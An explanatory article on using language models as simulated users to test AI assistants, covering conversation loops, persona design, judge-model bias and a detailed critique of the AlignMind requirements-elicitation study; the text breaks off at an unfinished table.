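# Simulating users with language models to test AI assistants

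## What simulated users are and why they are used in testing

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. A developer gives the model a goal, some private facts and a persona, which describes who the user is and how they behave. The model then chats with the assistant as a customer or student would, and the developer checks how well the assistant did. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant way to scale up interactive tests and list customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction among its uses.

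### Why a fixed list of questions falls short

A parent asks for a week of family dinners, and one assistant replies with seven recipes while another first asks how many people will eat and whether anyone has an allergy. The parent might then complain to the first assistant that Wednesday's noodles contain peanuts, but would answer the second assistant's questions. A tester who writes the parent's messages in advance has to guess the assistant's reply at every turn, and a wrong guess can produce a complaint about recipes that nobody has proposed.

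Corrections are the clearest case, since nobody can write one before the mistake exists. They are also common. *PersonaForge* (2026) examined sessions with assistants that run commands and open files, and found explicit error signals from users in 38.7% of the multi-turn sessions, about 19 times the single-turn rate. (A word list picked out the corrections, so the figure is approximate.)

In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a test does not account for this dependence. They took scenarios on which one assistant passed and another failed, each in its own conversation with a simulated user. When the failing assistant was given the user messages recorded from the passing assistant's conversation, its verdict changed to a pass in 45.8% of cases. When the passing assistant was given the messages from the failing assistant's conversation, its verdict changed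 to a failure in 54.2% of cases. Only 3.6% of verdicts changed when an assistant received user messages from its own earlier conversation. The gap is large, but some of it may be ordinary variation between runs, because this control does not show how often a fresh conversation with the same assistant would change the verdict. A script can also make a test easier. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 36.5% with a responsive simulated user and 43.5% when templates delivered the same information on a fixed schedule.

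### People, logs and simulations

Developers can test an assistant by recruiting people to talk to it. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) did this in *SimulatorArena* for mathematics tutoring and document writing. In their study, 107 paid workers held 909 conversations with nine assistants, at a total cost of around 10,000 dollars. On average, a conversation cost roughly 11 dollars and took more than 20 minutes. People are the standard of realism, although recruited participants often play a part too, and Zhou and colleagues concede that acting as a customer differs from having a customer's problem. Testers also have little control over how people's judgments vary. Among pairs of workers who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 78.5% rated the interaction differently, and 41.9% differed by more than a point on a ten-point scale. A second round of testing uses different people,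 so its scores are not fully comparable with those of the first.

Replaying old logs costs almost nothing extra and can be repeated exactly, but the users in those logs, who may be real people, were answering a different assistant. Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMemGym*, call this off-policy testing, as opposed to on-policy testing, in which each assistant has its own conversation. They compared the two on assistants that must remember facts about a user over many sessions. Across ten ways of organising memory around one language model, the design that ranked first on-policy ranked fourth off-policy. Among eight plain language models, six kept their rank. Replay may therefore be adequate for a rough comparison of models, but it can mislead a developer who is tuning the design of one assistant. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) holds the user's messages fixed to isolate how an assistant's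 earlier replies affect its final answer, and states that the measured effects exclude any later adaptation by the user.

Simulated users can adapt to an assistant's replies and cost much less than human participants. In Dou and colleagues' work, simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. In Cheng and colleagues' work, the simulated user cost between 2 and 17 cents per test case, depending on the model, while running one of the assistants under test cost about 13 dollars. Developers can also rerun the same simulated user later, or change one trait and keep the rest fixed. The weak point is realism, since simulated users tend to be more cooperative than people.

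### The conversation loop

Write $p$ for the persona and $s$ for the rest of the scenario: the domain, the goal, how much the user knows about the subject, and the facts the user holds. A turn $t$ consists of a user message $u_t$ and the assistant's reply $a_t$, and $h_t$ is the history of all turns up to that point, with $h_0$ empty. If $U$ is the simulated user and $A$ the assistant, then

$$u_t \sim U(\cdot \mid p, s, h_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim A(\cdot \mid h_{t-1}, u_t).$$

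The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its message, so the same inputs can produce different wording on another run. The assistant's standing instructions and tools belong to $A$. Apart from the letters, this is the formulation of Dou and colleagues, and Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, use nearly the same one. In practice the loop runs as follows:

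1. The developer puts $p$ and $s$ into the simulated user's prompt, and the model writes the opening message $u_1$.
2. Software passes that message, and nothing else from the simulated user's prompt, to the assistant.
3. The assistant replies, and the software appends the message and the reply to the history.
4. The simulated user receives the reply and either writes the next message or sends a stop signal.
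5. The exchange ends at the stop signal or at a preset limit $T$, and scoring begins.

The limit is there because the stop signal is unreliable. In *LLM Roleplay*, Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych (2024) built an early, very simple version of the loop. The model playing the user had to put its message in quotation marks and send an agreed word once it considered the goal accomplished. Models sometimes ignored the format or failed to stop. They also sometimes answered their own questions, writing both sides of the dialogue at once, at a rate of 69% for Vicuna, a small open model, and between 5 and 6% for the other three. The simulated users in Cheng and colleagues' tests are not allowed to end the conversation, because a test of long-term memory needs a long one. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which tests role-playing assistants, lets the user quit at any point before the limit.

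The two sides must hold different information. If the assistant had everything the user knows, Dou and colleagues point out, it could complete the task without engaging the user. The simulated user needs blinkers as well, since one that knew the marking scheme could steer the assistant towards it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, spell out the division, and most designs follow something close to it:

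| | Simulated user | Assistant under test |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and private facts | Sees them | Learns only what the user writes |
| Messages so far | Sees them | Sees them |
| Assistant's instructions and tools | Usually does not see them | Sees them |
| Reference answers and scoring criteria | Does not see them | Does not see them |

As a control, Deng and colleagues save one opening question and one first reply from each assistant in five of their six domains, then start every persona's conversation from that saved exchange. In the notation above, $h_1$ stays the same while $p$ varies, so differences in the opening exchange cannot explain later differences between personas.

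### Requirements, and what a simulation can yield

A requirement is a condition that software or an assistant must meet to satisfy a user. In the dinner example, the parent asks for seven dinners, which is an explicit requirement because it is stated outright. The parent also has a child with a peanut allergy and no time to cook for long on weekdays, but mentions neither. These are implicit requirements, which the user has but does not state until asked. Elicitation means asking questions to discover them. Refinement means turning a vague wish into something that can be checked, such as changing "quick" to "on the table within thirty minutes". *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tests elicitation with a simulated stakeholder that makes an initial request, then reveals implicit requirements under controlled conditions as the assistant asks questions. An evaluator scores how much the questions uncovered.

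The claim that simulation "produces requirements" can mean two things. One is that it produces a record of what the user wants built or done. In *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (2025), simulated users with a set domain and level of expertise describe a goal to an assistant. The assistant questions them, writes a requirements document and creates an automated workflow from it. For a parent planning meals, the record would be a short list: seven dinners, no peanuts, thirty minutes on weekdays.

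The other sense is a set of criteria that an assistant must meet to pass a test, such as "asks about allergies before proposing a recipe". Deng and colleagues use this sense. They write each persona's needs and the matching criteria before any conversation, and they score a need only after the user has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond. An assistant that avoids peanuts by luck may produce a menu that fits the record but still fail the criterion because it never asked about allergies.

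A program can check some criteria, for example by running the code an assistant wrote. Other criteria, such as whether an explanation was clear to a beginner, need a reader. In large-scale tests, that reader is usually a judge model, a language model that scores the conversation or the resulting work against a written list of criteria (a rubric). Judging is a separate task from playing the user, even when one model does both.

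Judge models make mistakes, so careful studies compare their judgments with people's. Zhou and colleagues used a judge model to screen conversations by human participants, and its labels matched one researcher's on 43 of the 51 conversations checked. Chen and colleagues use their judge only to extract evidence from the assistant's final reply, then apply fixed rules to reach the verdict. The extracted evidence matched human judgments in 88 to 90% of the cases checked. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that judge models favour text they generated, but Dou and colleagues tested five models that rated documents and found no such bias.

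### From hand-set rules to language models

Simulated users are older than today's chatbots. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes one used to train a spoken tourist-information system, because training took on the order of 10,000 dialogues and recorded collections typically held about 1,000. The simulated user had a goal (a bar in the centre that serves beer, plus its name, address and phone number) and an agenda, a stack of things still to say with the most urgent on top. When the system proposed a wine bar and asked about price, the program put the price on the stack and a correction above it, so it said "No, beer please!" first. Internally, the program used coded acts such as inform(drinks = beer). In a later trial, 40 people held 160 dialogues with the trained system, and 145 of those dialogues ended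 with a suitable venue. Such simulators are usually called "rule-based", but *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) argues that the agenda method is a probabilistic framework. Experts set the probabilities by rule in 2007, but a developer could also learn them from data.

Language models removed most of the manual work of building simulated users. According to Ni and colleagues, one general model could now play users across many tasks, and a written prompt replaced the large amounts of user data or the purpose-built program needed earlier. In a typical study from this stage, by Tamoyan and colleagues, twenty people each pursued ten goals in mathematics, coding and general knowledge with a chatbot, producing 200 dialogues. Four language models then played the same people from a description of their age group, gender, race, education and native language, producing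 800 more. With one of those models, adding the full description roughly doubled a standard measure of varied vocabulary, which is evidence of livelier wording but not much evidence that a given person would have written it.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) made the method familiar in tests of AI agents. It simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer from an instruction that the agent never sees. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money. Her instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and the customer cannot see the tool calls. The episode ends when the customer sends a stop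 marker or the agent has taken 30 actions.

No judge model is involved. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until only one final state of the database was correct, so a program can compare the actual state with that one and check that the agent told the customer any figures she asked for. The check is quick but has a blind spot: an agent that issues the return without asking for confirmation breaks the policy and can still pass. Because the simulated customer words things differently each time, the benchmark also measures consistency. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimated chance that $k$ attempts would all succeed is

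$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. Six successes in eight attempts give 0.75 for $k=1$ and about 0.54 for $k=2$. In 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4o, solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its chance of solving the same task eight times running was below 25%. Those scores are now history.

The design is still in use, although the scores are out of date. *T1-Bench* (2026) also pairs a simulated customer with an assistant that uses tools. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, adds a telecom domain. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the user in this domain can operate tools too, much as a caller to technical support has to press the buttons. Some of the work has also gone back to fixed rules. Chen and colleagues found that a freely prompted user could drift from its scenario or give facts away at the wrong moment. In their simulator, a language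 model interprets the assistant's reply, fixed rules choose what the user does next, and a language model puts that into words.

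## A complete example: 150 simulated conversations that produce requirements

*Towards Conversational Development Environments* describes AlignMind, an assistant for people who want a piece of software but have only a rough idea of what it should do. Keheliya Gallaba and four colleagues, at Huawei Canada and two Canadian universities, built it. AlignMind asks the user questions, writes a requirements document, and then writes a workflow, which is a numbered list of steps for software to carry out. Six software engineers tried early versions. The main test needed far more conversations than the researchers could easily collect from people, so a language model played the user in 150 scenarios. The researchers also published their prompts, so a reader can follow the pipeline from the first instruction to the last score and see where it has gaps.

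### Building the scenarios

A language model first named ten domains in which people might want to automate something. The researchers paired each domain with three personas (casual, indecisive and rude), which made 30 configurations, and drew an expertise level at random for each one: novice, intermediate or expert. A template then supplied the start of a sentence:

*As {expertise level} in {domain}, {opening phrase} ...*

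The opening phrase was either "I would like to" or "I am looking for a way to". A model finished the sentence five times for each configuration, so the study had $10 \times 3 \times 5 = 150$ scenarios.

One opening the template produces is "As a novice in artificial intelligence, I am looking for a way to". In the paper's example, the model completed it by asking for an automated service to send bi-weekly notices of AI conferences and workshops to the user's calendar. The model had to write one short sentence, choose a goal that external services could achieve without manual work, and avoid repeating earlier goals.

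That sentence is the only information the simulated user has about its needs. In the dinner example, the child's peanut allergy was specified before the conversation began, so the assistant could discover it or miss it. Here, if the assistant asks which conferences matter, the model playing the user has to make up an answer. Nobody can check whether AlignMind found the right requirements, because none existed beforehand.

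The random draw also spreads expertise unevenly. Crossing ten domains, three personas and three expertise levels would take 90 configurations. The study uses 30, with only one level for each pairing of domain and persona, so no domain has both a rude novice and a rude expert to compare. If each level was drawn independently and with equal probability, there was about a 15% chance that at least one combination of persona and expertise never occurred. Gallaba and colleagues do not report how often each combination occurred.

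### The three personas and where they came from

Each persona has its own prompt, with slots for the domain and the expertise level. The casual user is warm, empathetic and curious, is happy to share an anecdote, and will gently nudge the assistant if it gets stuck. The indecisive user is timid, hints at things, waits for questions and may change their mind. The rude user is "feeling a bit overwhelmed today", impatient and possibly brusque, but must also maintain "self-awareness and a keen focus on efficiency" while "balancing your annoyance with the need for effective communication". This prompt doesn't contain the word "rude", and it describes someone more like a busy colleague than a customer who insults the chatbot.

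All three prompts also include a note that people who face several questions at once tend to answer only one or a few. This is realistic, but it has little effect on AlignMind, whose instructions allow only one question per message.

It is unclear how much of this reached the conversations. For the simulated user's instructions, the methods section refers to a different prompt, which mentions no persona, expertise level or domain. It reminds the model that it is the human and tells it to give short, clear answers that stick to the assistant's questions, and to write STOP once the requirements seem complete. It begins with "Remember", so it may have followed a persona prompt as a reminder, but the paper does not explain how the two combine. If the model received both, the instructions conflicted, because an indecisive user who hints and wanders cannot also give short, clear answers that stick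 to the question. If it received only the second prompt, the three personas were just labels, since the printed template for goals has no slot for a persona either.

Gallaba and colleagues took the labels from *What should I wear to a party in a Greek taverna?* (Maronikolakis, Peleteiro Ramallo and colleagues, 2024), which tests a shopping assistant at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Its three personas are also casual, indecisive and rude, but none is cordial. Its casual customer writes just enough, knows the assistant is a chatbot and uses it as a tool. AlignMind's casual user is also brief but is warm, so the two are quite different. The rude customer changed as well. In the fashion study, this customer is annoyed at the chatbot and wants a short conversation, and the description doesn't mention self-awareness. Only the indecisive customer is nearly unchanged.

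In the fashion study, GPT-3.5 played a customer who wanted a particular item, such as black utility Carhartt trousers, or something to suit a theme, such as the party in the title. The assistant could write a message or search the shop. The researchers read every conversation and deleted those in which the customer strayed from the item or didn't behave as the prompt specified, for example by being neutral when the persona was rude. Their English dataset had 1,334 conversations, including some in which the customer's only message came from a template. Gallaba and colleagues report no comparable check that their simulated users stayed in character.

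In the shopping task, each customer with an item to buy started from a known description, so a program could measure how closely the assistant's search terms matched that description. GPT-4 scored 88.5 out of 100 in English, and three versions of GPT-3.5 with different instructions scored between 87.4 and 88.1. These differences are small, but the score did not depend on a judge model's opinion of the conversation.

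Maronikolakis and colleagues do not report results by persona, and none of the eight fields they list for each dataset record contains the persona. Two studies have therefore used these three personas without reporting whether an assistant does worse with the rude user than with the casual one.

### One conversation from start to finish

In the AlignMind paper's running example, a user asks for an app with detailed weather forecasts for particular regions. Several agents handle the request, each a language model with its own prompt, because the researchers found that a single model did worse when given one long prompt with many objectives. A router reads the message and passes it to the requirement refiner, the agent that talks to the user.

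Before the refiner asks anything, other agents plan the interview. One proposes three sets of up to five topics each, a second assesses the sets, and the first then chooses one. For the weather app, the topics are user needs and goals, core features, data sources, technology and deployment platforms. A third agent writes up to five questions per topic. Under "user needs and goals", for example, the questions might cover which regions the user cares about, whether forecasts should be hourly or daily, and whether wind and humidity matter.

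The refiner then works through the topics, asking one question at a time. It moves on when it judges that the answers cover the topic, or after five questions on that topic, so the interview can run to 25 questions.

After every user message, two helper agents reread the whole dialogue. Gallaba and colleagues call this part of the design "theory of mind", a term from psychology for inferring what another person knows, wants or feels. One helper guesses the user's expertise by answering five yes-or-no questions about their messages (do they show goodwill, mention past experience, organise information, use metaphors, read fluently?) and looking at the number of words, long words and negations. In the weather example, it returns "Novice" after the first message, and the refiner avoids jargon from then on. The other helper labels the sentiment negative, neutral or positive, which may lead the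 refiner to rephrase a question, change its tone or move on.

Several of the cues for expertise also depend on persona. A casual user can easily include goodwill and metaphors, while a rude expert who replies in six words shows few signs of expertise. The researchers could easily have measured this problem by comparing each scenario's assigned expertise level with the level AlignMind guessed after each message, but they report no such comparison.

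Once the refiner decides the topics have been covered, it summarises the dialogue as a requirements document. Another agent turns this document into a workflow of numbered, one-sentence steps, with calls to outside services where needed, and a program removes any surrounding text. The researchers treat the workflow as a check on the requirements, which probably have a gap if the agent cannot write a coherent plan from them. They did not run the workflows. The user can still ask for changes to the workflow, such as replacing one weather service with another in the third step.

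### Five criteria from another hundred conversations

The researchers needed a rubric to score all this but knew of none for refining requirements through conversation. They had language models produce one from a separate set of 100 simulated dialogues, covering 20 domains with five goals each. The simulated user had the persona-free prompt, and a simple questioning assistant replaced AlignMind. Further model calls extracted the requirements from each dialogue and wrote a workflow.

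Another model then read each dialogue with its two documents and gave reasons why they were good. Its prompt allowed it to answer that it had found none, but it produced three reasons for every one of the 100 cases. From these 300 reasons a model distilled a short list of criteria, guided by four maxims of good conversation: be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The researchers removed duplicates by hand, and two of them reviewed the final five:

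1. The assistant accurately identifies what the user intends.
2. The requirements capture all of that intent, including the user's preferences.
3. The requirements are relevant to achieving it.
4. The workflow has detailed, actionable steps in order.
5. The workflow is feasible and free of errors.

The list is based on strengths, so it covers few of the ways a conversation can go wrong. An assistant could ask the same question three times and still earn full marks. The criteria are the same for every user, whereas other tests use criteria written for each user's particular needs.

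Three judge models scored each case: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all from 2024. For each criterion, a judge first gave its reasoning and then chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" (0 points) through "neutral" (5) to "strongly agree" (10), in steps of 2.5. Each judge did this three times, and the researchers averaged the repeats. The overall score is the mean across the criteria. If a judge strongly agrees with the first and third, agrees with the second and fourth, and is neutral on the fifth, the score is

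$$S = \frac{10 + 7.5 + 10 + 7.5 + 5}{5} = 8.$$

The panel's score for a scenario is the median of the three judges' overall scores.

As a check, the researchers compared the panel's preferences between AlignMind's output and the alternative with people's preferences on 20 scenarios. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.685, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each option were chosen about half the time, 0.685 would mean agreement on roughly 17 of the 20 scenarios. That is respectable, but with so few scenarios a rough 95% interval for kappa runs from below 0.4 to about 1. The check also covers only which output is better, not whether a score of 9 or 10 is deserved.

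### Results against a single prompt

The comparison system, or baseline, was a single language model with a simple prompt to gather requirements and create a workflow. The simulated user went through all 150 scenarios with both systems.

| Median across 150 scenarios | AlignMind | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 10 | 10 | 9.08 |
| Distinct content words in the requirements | 266.5 | 33 |
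| Rounds of conversation | 13 | 4 |
| Calls to a language model | 74.5 | 7 |

AlignMind's overall score was higher in 122 scenarios, or 81%. The median improvement was 7.4%, and individual scenarios ranged from a loss of 13.9% to a gain of 36.4%. The difference in overall scores was statistically significant for each judge.

The scores make it hard to see how much better AlignMind is, because the baseline was already close to the maximum of 10. AlignMind's median of 10 means that in at least half the scenarios, a judge strongly agreed with all five criteria on all three attempts. An assistant that earns "strongly agree" on three criteria and "agree" on the other two scores 9, so the typical gap is about one step on two criteria.

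The ceiling also makes one of the paper's conclusions less certain. Gallaba and colleagues conclude that AlignMind helps most with difficult cases because the largest relative improvements came in scenarios where the baseline scored lowest. They may be right, but a scenario on which the baseline scored 9.8 could not have improved by more than about 2%. The 36% gain was possible only because the baseline had scored 7.3 or less.

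On the individual criteria, no judge found a difference in how well the two systems identified the user's intent, the criterion closest to the purpose of asking questions. The judges disagreed on the relevance of the requirements: Llama rated the baseline higher, GPT-4o rated AlignMind slightly higher, and GPT-4o mini found no difference. All three rated AlignMind higher on completeness, but only Llama by a wide margin. Every judge gave AlignMind its largest lead on the detail and order of the workflow. AlignMind seems to have written better plans, but the evidence that it understood users better is weaker.

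The eightfold difference in distinct words may partly reflect the length of the documents. Gallaba and colleagues removed common words such as "the" and counted how many different words remained, and longer documents naturally have more. The parent planning dinners had only three requirements, and a document with 266 different words could still miss one of them, such as the allergy. The researchers acknowledge that the amount of content is an unreliable measure on its own, because an assistant can invent content. They therefore asked the judges to rate, from 0 to 5, how consistent the requirements were with the dialogue. Every judge's median rating was 5 for both systems. This is some evidence that the assistant didn't invent requirements, although the simulated user had invented most of the details.

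Longer conversations count as a success in the study because earlier research had found that language models rush to a solution before they have enough information. Thirteen rounds may well be better than four when the request is vague, but a simulated user doesn't get bored or run out of time, so the test doesn't measure the burden of nine extra rounds on a real user. AlignMind also required more computation, using about 30 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write text. The comparison doesn't show which component helped, because AlignMind added planned topics, two guessing helpers and separate agents all at once. A single model with instructions to ask a dozen questions might have achieved much of the same improvement.

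### Comparisons the study leaves out

The researchers used three personas but don't report separate results for each. A median over all 150 scenarios could hide that an assistant does well with casual users and badly with rude ones. AlignMind was also partly prepared for the test, since the refiner's prompt mentions that a user might be rude or indecisive, which are two of the three test personas.

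Evidence from customer service shows why a breakdown matters. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested twelve versions of an agent, some deliberately weakened, with simulated customers who differed in patience, cooperativeness and assertiveness. Replacing the default customer with a mix of six personas cut average task success from 0.47 to 0.27. The agent completed tasks equally often for anxious and sceptical customers, but a language model's satisfaction ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction scores can therefore depend on who the user is even when the agent performs equally well.

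The judges' prompt in the AlignMind study doesn't include the user's persona or expertise and describes every user as "a human software developer". A judge that follows this description has no basis for marking down an explanation that a novice couldn't follow.

The most useful missing comparison may be between the simulated users and the six engineers. The engineers came from a technology company's internal mailing lists and had a median of eight years' experience in software development. Each was interviewed for 60 to 90 minutes, including a session with a prototype. All six thought such a tool would be useful, but two found it repetitive, one described its requirements as "cookie-cutter", and another thought the conversation felt scripted. When this last engineer added extra details to an exchange, the assistant responded to two things at once and lost track of the conversation. A simulated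 user told to stick to the assistant's questions is unlikely to expose that fault.

The researchers recorded how long each engineer's session took and how many rounds it had, but the paper reports no comparison with the simulated sessions. The comparison would have been rough, because the engineers used successive prototypes and none was new to software, but it could have shown whether real users also tolerate 13 rounds. The paper's list of threats to validity covers random variation, the choice of models and the scoring criteria, but not whether the simulated users behave like people.

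### Models in every role

Language models invented the domains and goals, played the users, ran both assistants, gave the reasons behind the criteria, drafted the criteria and awarded the scores. People edited the criteria and gave their preferences on 20 scenarios. Using models for so many steps risks circularity. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on scoring written reports, calls it "circular judgments" when the model that generated a text also scores it. This can inflate the scores, and it can happen by accident if generation and scoring share an underlying model or a similar prompt.

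Gallaba and colleagues chose judges from two model families because they knew that judges can favour their own output. But they also report using those families, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, in their implementation, so the judges were not independent of the systems they scored.

A rubric of separate criteria does not remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas, and measured how often a judge passed answers on criteria they had failed. An unbiased judge would have the same error rate on its own answers as on answers from unrelated models, so the ratio of the two rates would be 1. On a set of coding tests, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, an extreme case, while most other judges were between 1 and 2. On medical conversations, where the criteria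 are more subjective, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, but Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, so it was stricter on its own answers than on others. In a test of instruction-following, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

The judges' preference for their own model family may not explain AlignMind's lead, though. If AlignMind and the baseline ran on the same model, that preference would have raised both scores, and much of the effect would cancel out. It is harder to rule out that AlignMind leads because its prompt and the criteria share an idea of good work. AlignMind's main prompt sets "detailed and actionable plans" as the goal, and so does the assistant's prompt in the 100 dialogues used to produce the criteria. The fourth criterion rewards detailed and actionable workflows, and AlignMind has its largest lead on this criterion with every judge.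 The lead may be real, but the test partly measures whether AlignMind followed its own instructions.

Adding judges may not reduce a bias of this kind, because different models can make the same mistakes. Bodhwani and colleagues had four judges from two companies compare customer-service agents whose true success rates were known and nearly equal. The best single judge chose the worse agent in 27 of 87 pairs, and the average of all four was wrong equally often. They also found a Claude judge rated Claude agents about 0.75 points too high on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT judge, though this did not change the overall ranking of agents.

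A stricter design would use three different model families for the simulated user, the assistant and the judge. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a test of multi-turn dialogue, sets this as a rule but still uses one Gemini model as both user and judge. As safeguards, it shows the simulated user the persona but not the rubric, and runs a second analysis with a DeepSeek model as judge. Changing only the judge leaves the original user's behaviour in the transcripts, so *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tests AI agents, replaced both roles together and ran every conversation again. Claude Opus 4.6 came first whether Claude, Gemini or GPT models played user and judge, so its lead did not depend on having its own family in those roles. The scores still changed a great deal. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, GPT-5.4's score was 13.1 percentage points lower than with Claude in both roles, and the other two assistants'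 scores were 25 points lower on average. With Gemini in both roles, Gemini's score fell more than its rivals' scores did. These changes came partly from differences in how lenient the judges were and partly from differences in how quickly the simulated users gave information away.

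## Choosing personas and setting their tone

A developer who needs only a few personas can write them by hand, like the casual, indecisive and rude users in the AlignMind study. For dozens or hundreds, a language model usually writes them, starting from a description of the chatbot, a few examples, a set of personality scores or a single request supplied by the developer. This starting point largely determines how the resulting users can differ from one another. Some developers also optimise the generator so that its personas cover more kinds of user.

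### Starting from a description or a few examples

*ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) needs only a short file on the chatbot's purpose, tasks, constraints and known limitations. The developer chooses how many personas to generate and whether they should be standard or challenging, and GPT-4o writes them. Standard personas should resemble normal users as closely as possible. For challenging ones, the prompt suggests behaviours such as sarcasm, impatience, trouble with the language, contradictory answers and frequent changes of mind. Each persona has a name, an age, a background, a low, medium or high level on each of five personality traits, conversational habits and a task.

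One of the two chatbots in the study gives tourist information about Cambridge. Its standard users include Liam Carter, a software engineer from London who dislikes small talk and wants a hotel and somewhere to have dinner. Its challenging users include "Ava the Sarcastic Traveler", who hides her real requests in jokes and wants the "best" average-rated restaurant in town.

This method needs no records of earlier conversations, so it works before a chatbot has had any users, but the personas depend heavily on the description. Early personas kept asking about amenities in hotel rooms, which the tourist chatbot had no information about. The researchers added this limitation to the file so that such questions wouldn't dominate the results. That made the results easier to interpret, but real tourists may well ask about hotel rooms too.

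In *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems*, Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi (2025) start from ten personas they wrote themselves. Their two chatbots interview people in Japanese, one about travel and the other about sweets, so every persona needs something to say on the topic. Risako Machiyama, for example, is a 49-year-old office worker who talks fast, travels about once a year, last went to Taiwan with her family and books through a travel agency. The researchers give GPT-4o the ten examples and use it to generate about 25 new personas at a time, until there are 100.

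To vary how these people talk, Nakano and colleagues add two axes of communication style. The first is elaborateness. Users at the high end repeat themselves and bring up matters nobody asked about, while those at the low end are brief and direct. The second is anthropomorphism, which here means treating the chatbot as a person. Users at the high end talk to it like a human being and test it by suddenly changing the subject, while those at the low end use simple sentences and cooperate. The researchers considered using standard personality traits instead, but expected a direct description of speaking style to work better.

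### Starting from personality scores

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a user with five scores between 0 and 1, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and emotional volatility). Software converts each score into one of five levels, each with its own wording, to produce a written prompt for the simulated user. Agreeableness below 0.2 becomes "competitive, skeptical, challenging", and above 0.8 it becomes "highly accommodating, conflict-averse". Developers can add other traits, such as patience or skill with technology.

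The scores make it easy to generate a population of users. The developer sets an average and a standard deviation for each trait, and the software draws each user's scores from a normal distribution. It changes any score below 0 to 0 and any score above 1 to 1. If the average agreeableness is 0.2 and the standard deviation is also 0.2, about 16% of the users will score exactly 0.

To find out how varied a population is, Agarwal and colleagues compare pairs of personas by weighted cosine similarity. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are two users' scores on trait $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight the developer gives that trait, then

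$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_j w_j^2\, a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\, a_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\, b_j^2}}.$$

Suppose one user scores 0.1 on agreeableness and 0.9 on neuroticism, another has the reverse scores, and both score 0.5 on the other three traits. With every weight set to 1, the numerator is $3(0.25) + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.93$. Each sum under a square root is $3(0.25) + 0.01 + 0.81 = 1.57$, so the similarity is $0.93/1.57 \approx 0.59$. Doubling the weights on agreeableness and neuroticism lowers it to about 0.36.

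Two personas can have a similarity of 1 without being identical, contrary to what Agarwal and colleagues say. A user who scores 0.1 on every trait and one who scores 0.9 on every trait have a similarity of exactly 1, even though one is challenging and the other avoids conflict. This happens because the formula compares the proportions between scores and ignores their overall level. A developer who used the measure to remove near-duplicates could therefore delete the contrast they wanted to test. Subtracting 0.5 from every score first would fix this example, since the similarity would then be −1.

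### Rewriting one request in eight styles

A developer can also skip the full persona and vary only the request. The phone maker vivo does this in its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that operates apps on a phone. A language model takes one function of an app and writes a request for it in the style of each of eight people. The output is a set of single messages for training the phone model, with no user behind them who could answer a question. The report's example is a request to download an English language pack for offline translation:

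| Persona | Style | What the request becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Plain | Asks for the English pack and worries about having no internet |
| Student | Slang | Wants "the offline translation" before boarding; no language given |
| Programmer | Terse | "English offline pack. Download." |
| Business professional | Formal | Politely asks for the English pack for a flight |
| Older person | Rambling, anxious | Asks if translation will still work, then wants "one" saved; no language given |
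| Delivery rider | Urgent, clipped | "English one, the offline kind. Quick." |
| Travel blogger | Lively | Is flying to Thailand and wants a pack; no language given |
| Stay-at-home mother | Gentle, multitasking | Wants the download once the baby sleeps, plus baby-food recipes; no language given |

These rewrites change more than style. Half of them leave out the language, the blogger might reasonably want Thai, and the mother has added a second task and a condition about when to start. This variety may be useful in training data, but in a test, if an assistant failed with the mother and succeeded with the programmer, nobody could tell whether her manner or her recipes caused the failure.

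### What tone has to change

A simulated user's tone makes a test harder only if it affects their behaviour as well as their wording: how much they write, how long they will wait, how willingly they answer questions, how they react to mistakes and when they give up. A user who swears at the assistant but answers every question in full, forgives every mistake and stays to the end is still easy to help.

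These behaviours don't always change together. *Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial services that test telephone agents with simulated callers. Each service was given the same three personas: Olivia, who is blunt, demanding and quick to anger; Sophia, who is in a hurry; and Chloe, who is calm and polite. The researchers expected Olivia to be impatient and uncooperative. They expected Sophia to be impatient too, but to cooperate and explain herself clearly because she wants the call to end. A single setting from "nice" to "nasty" could not produce both callers.

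Here is how three users might ask for the same week of family dinners, and what they might do next:

| | Warm | Rude | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|
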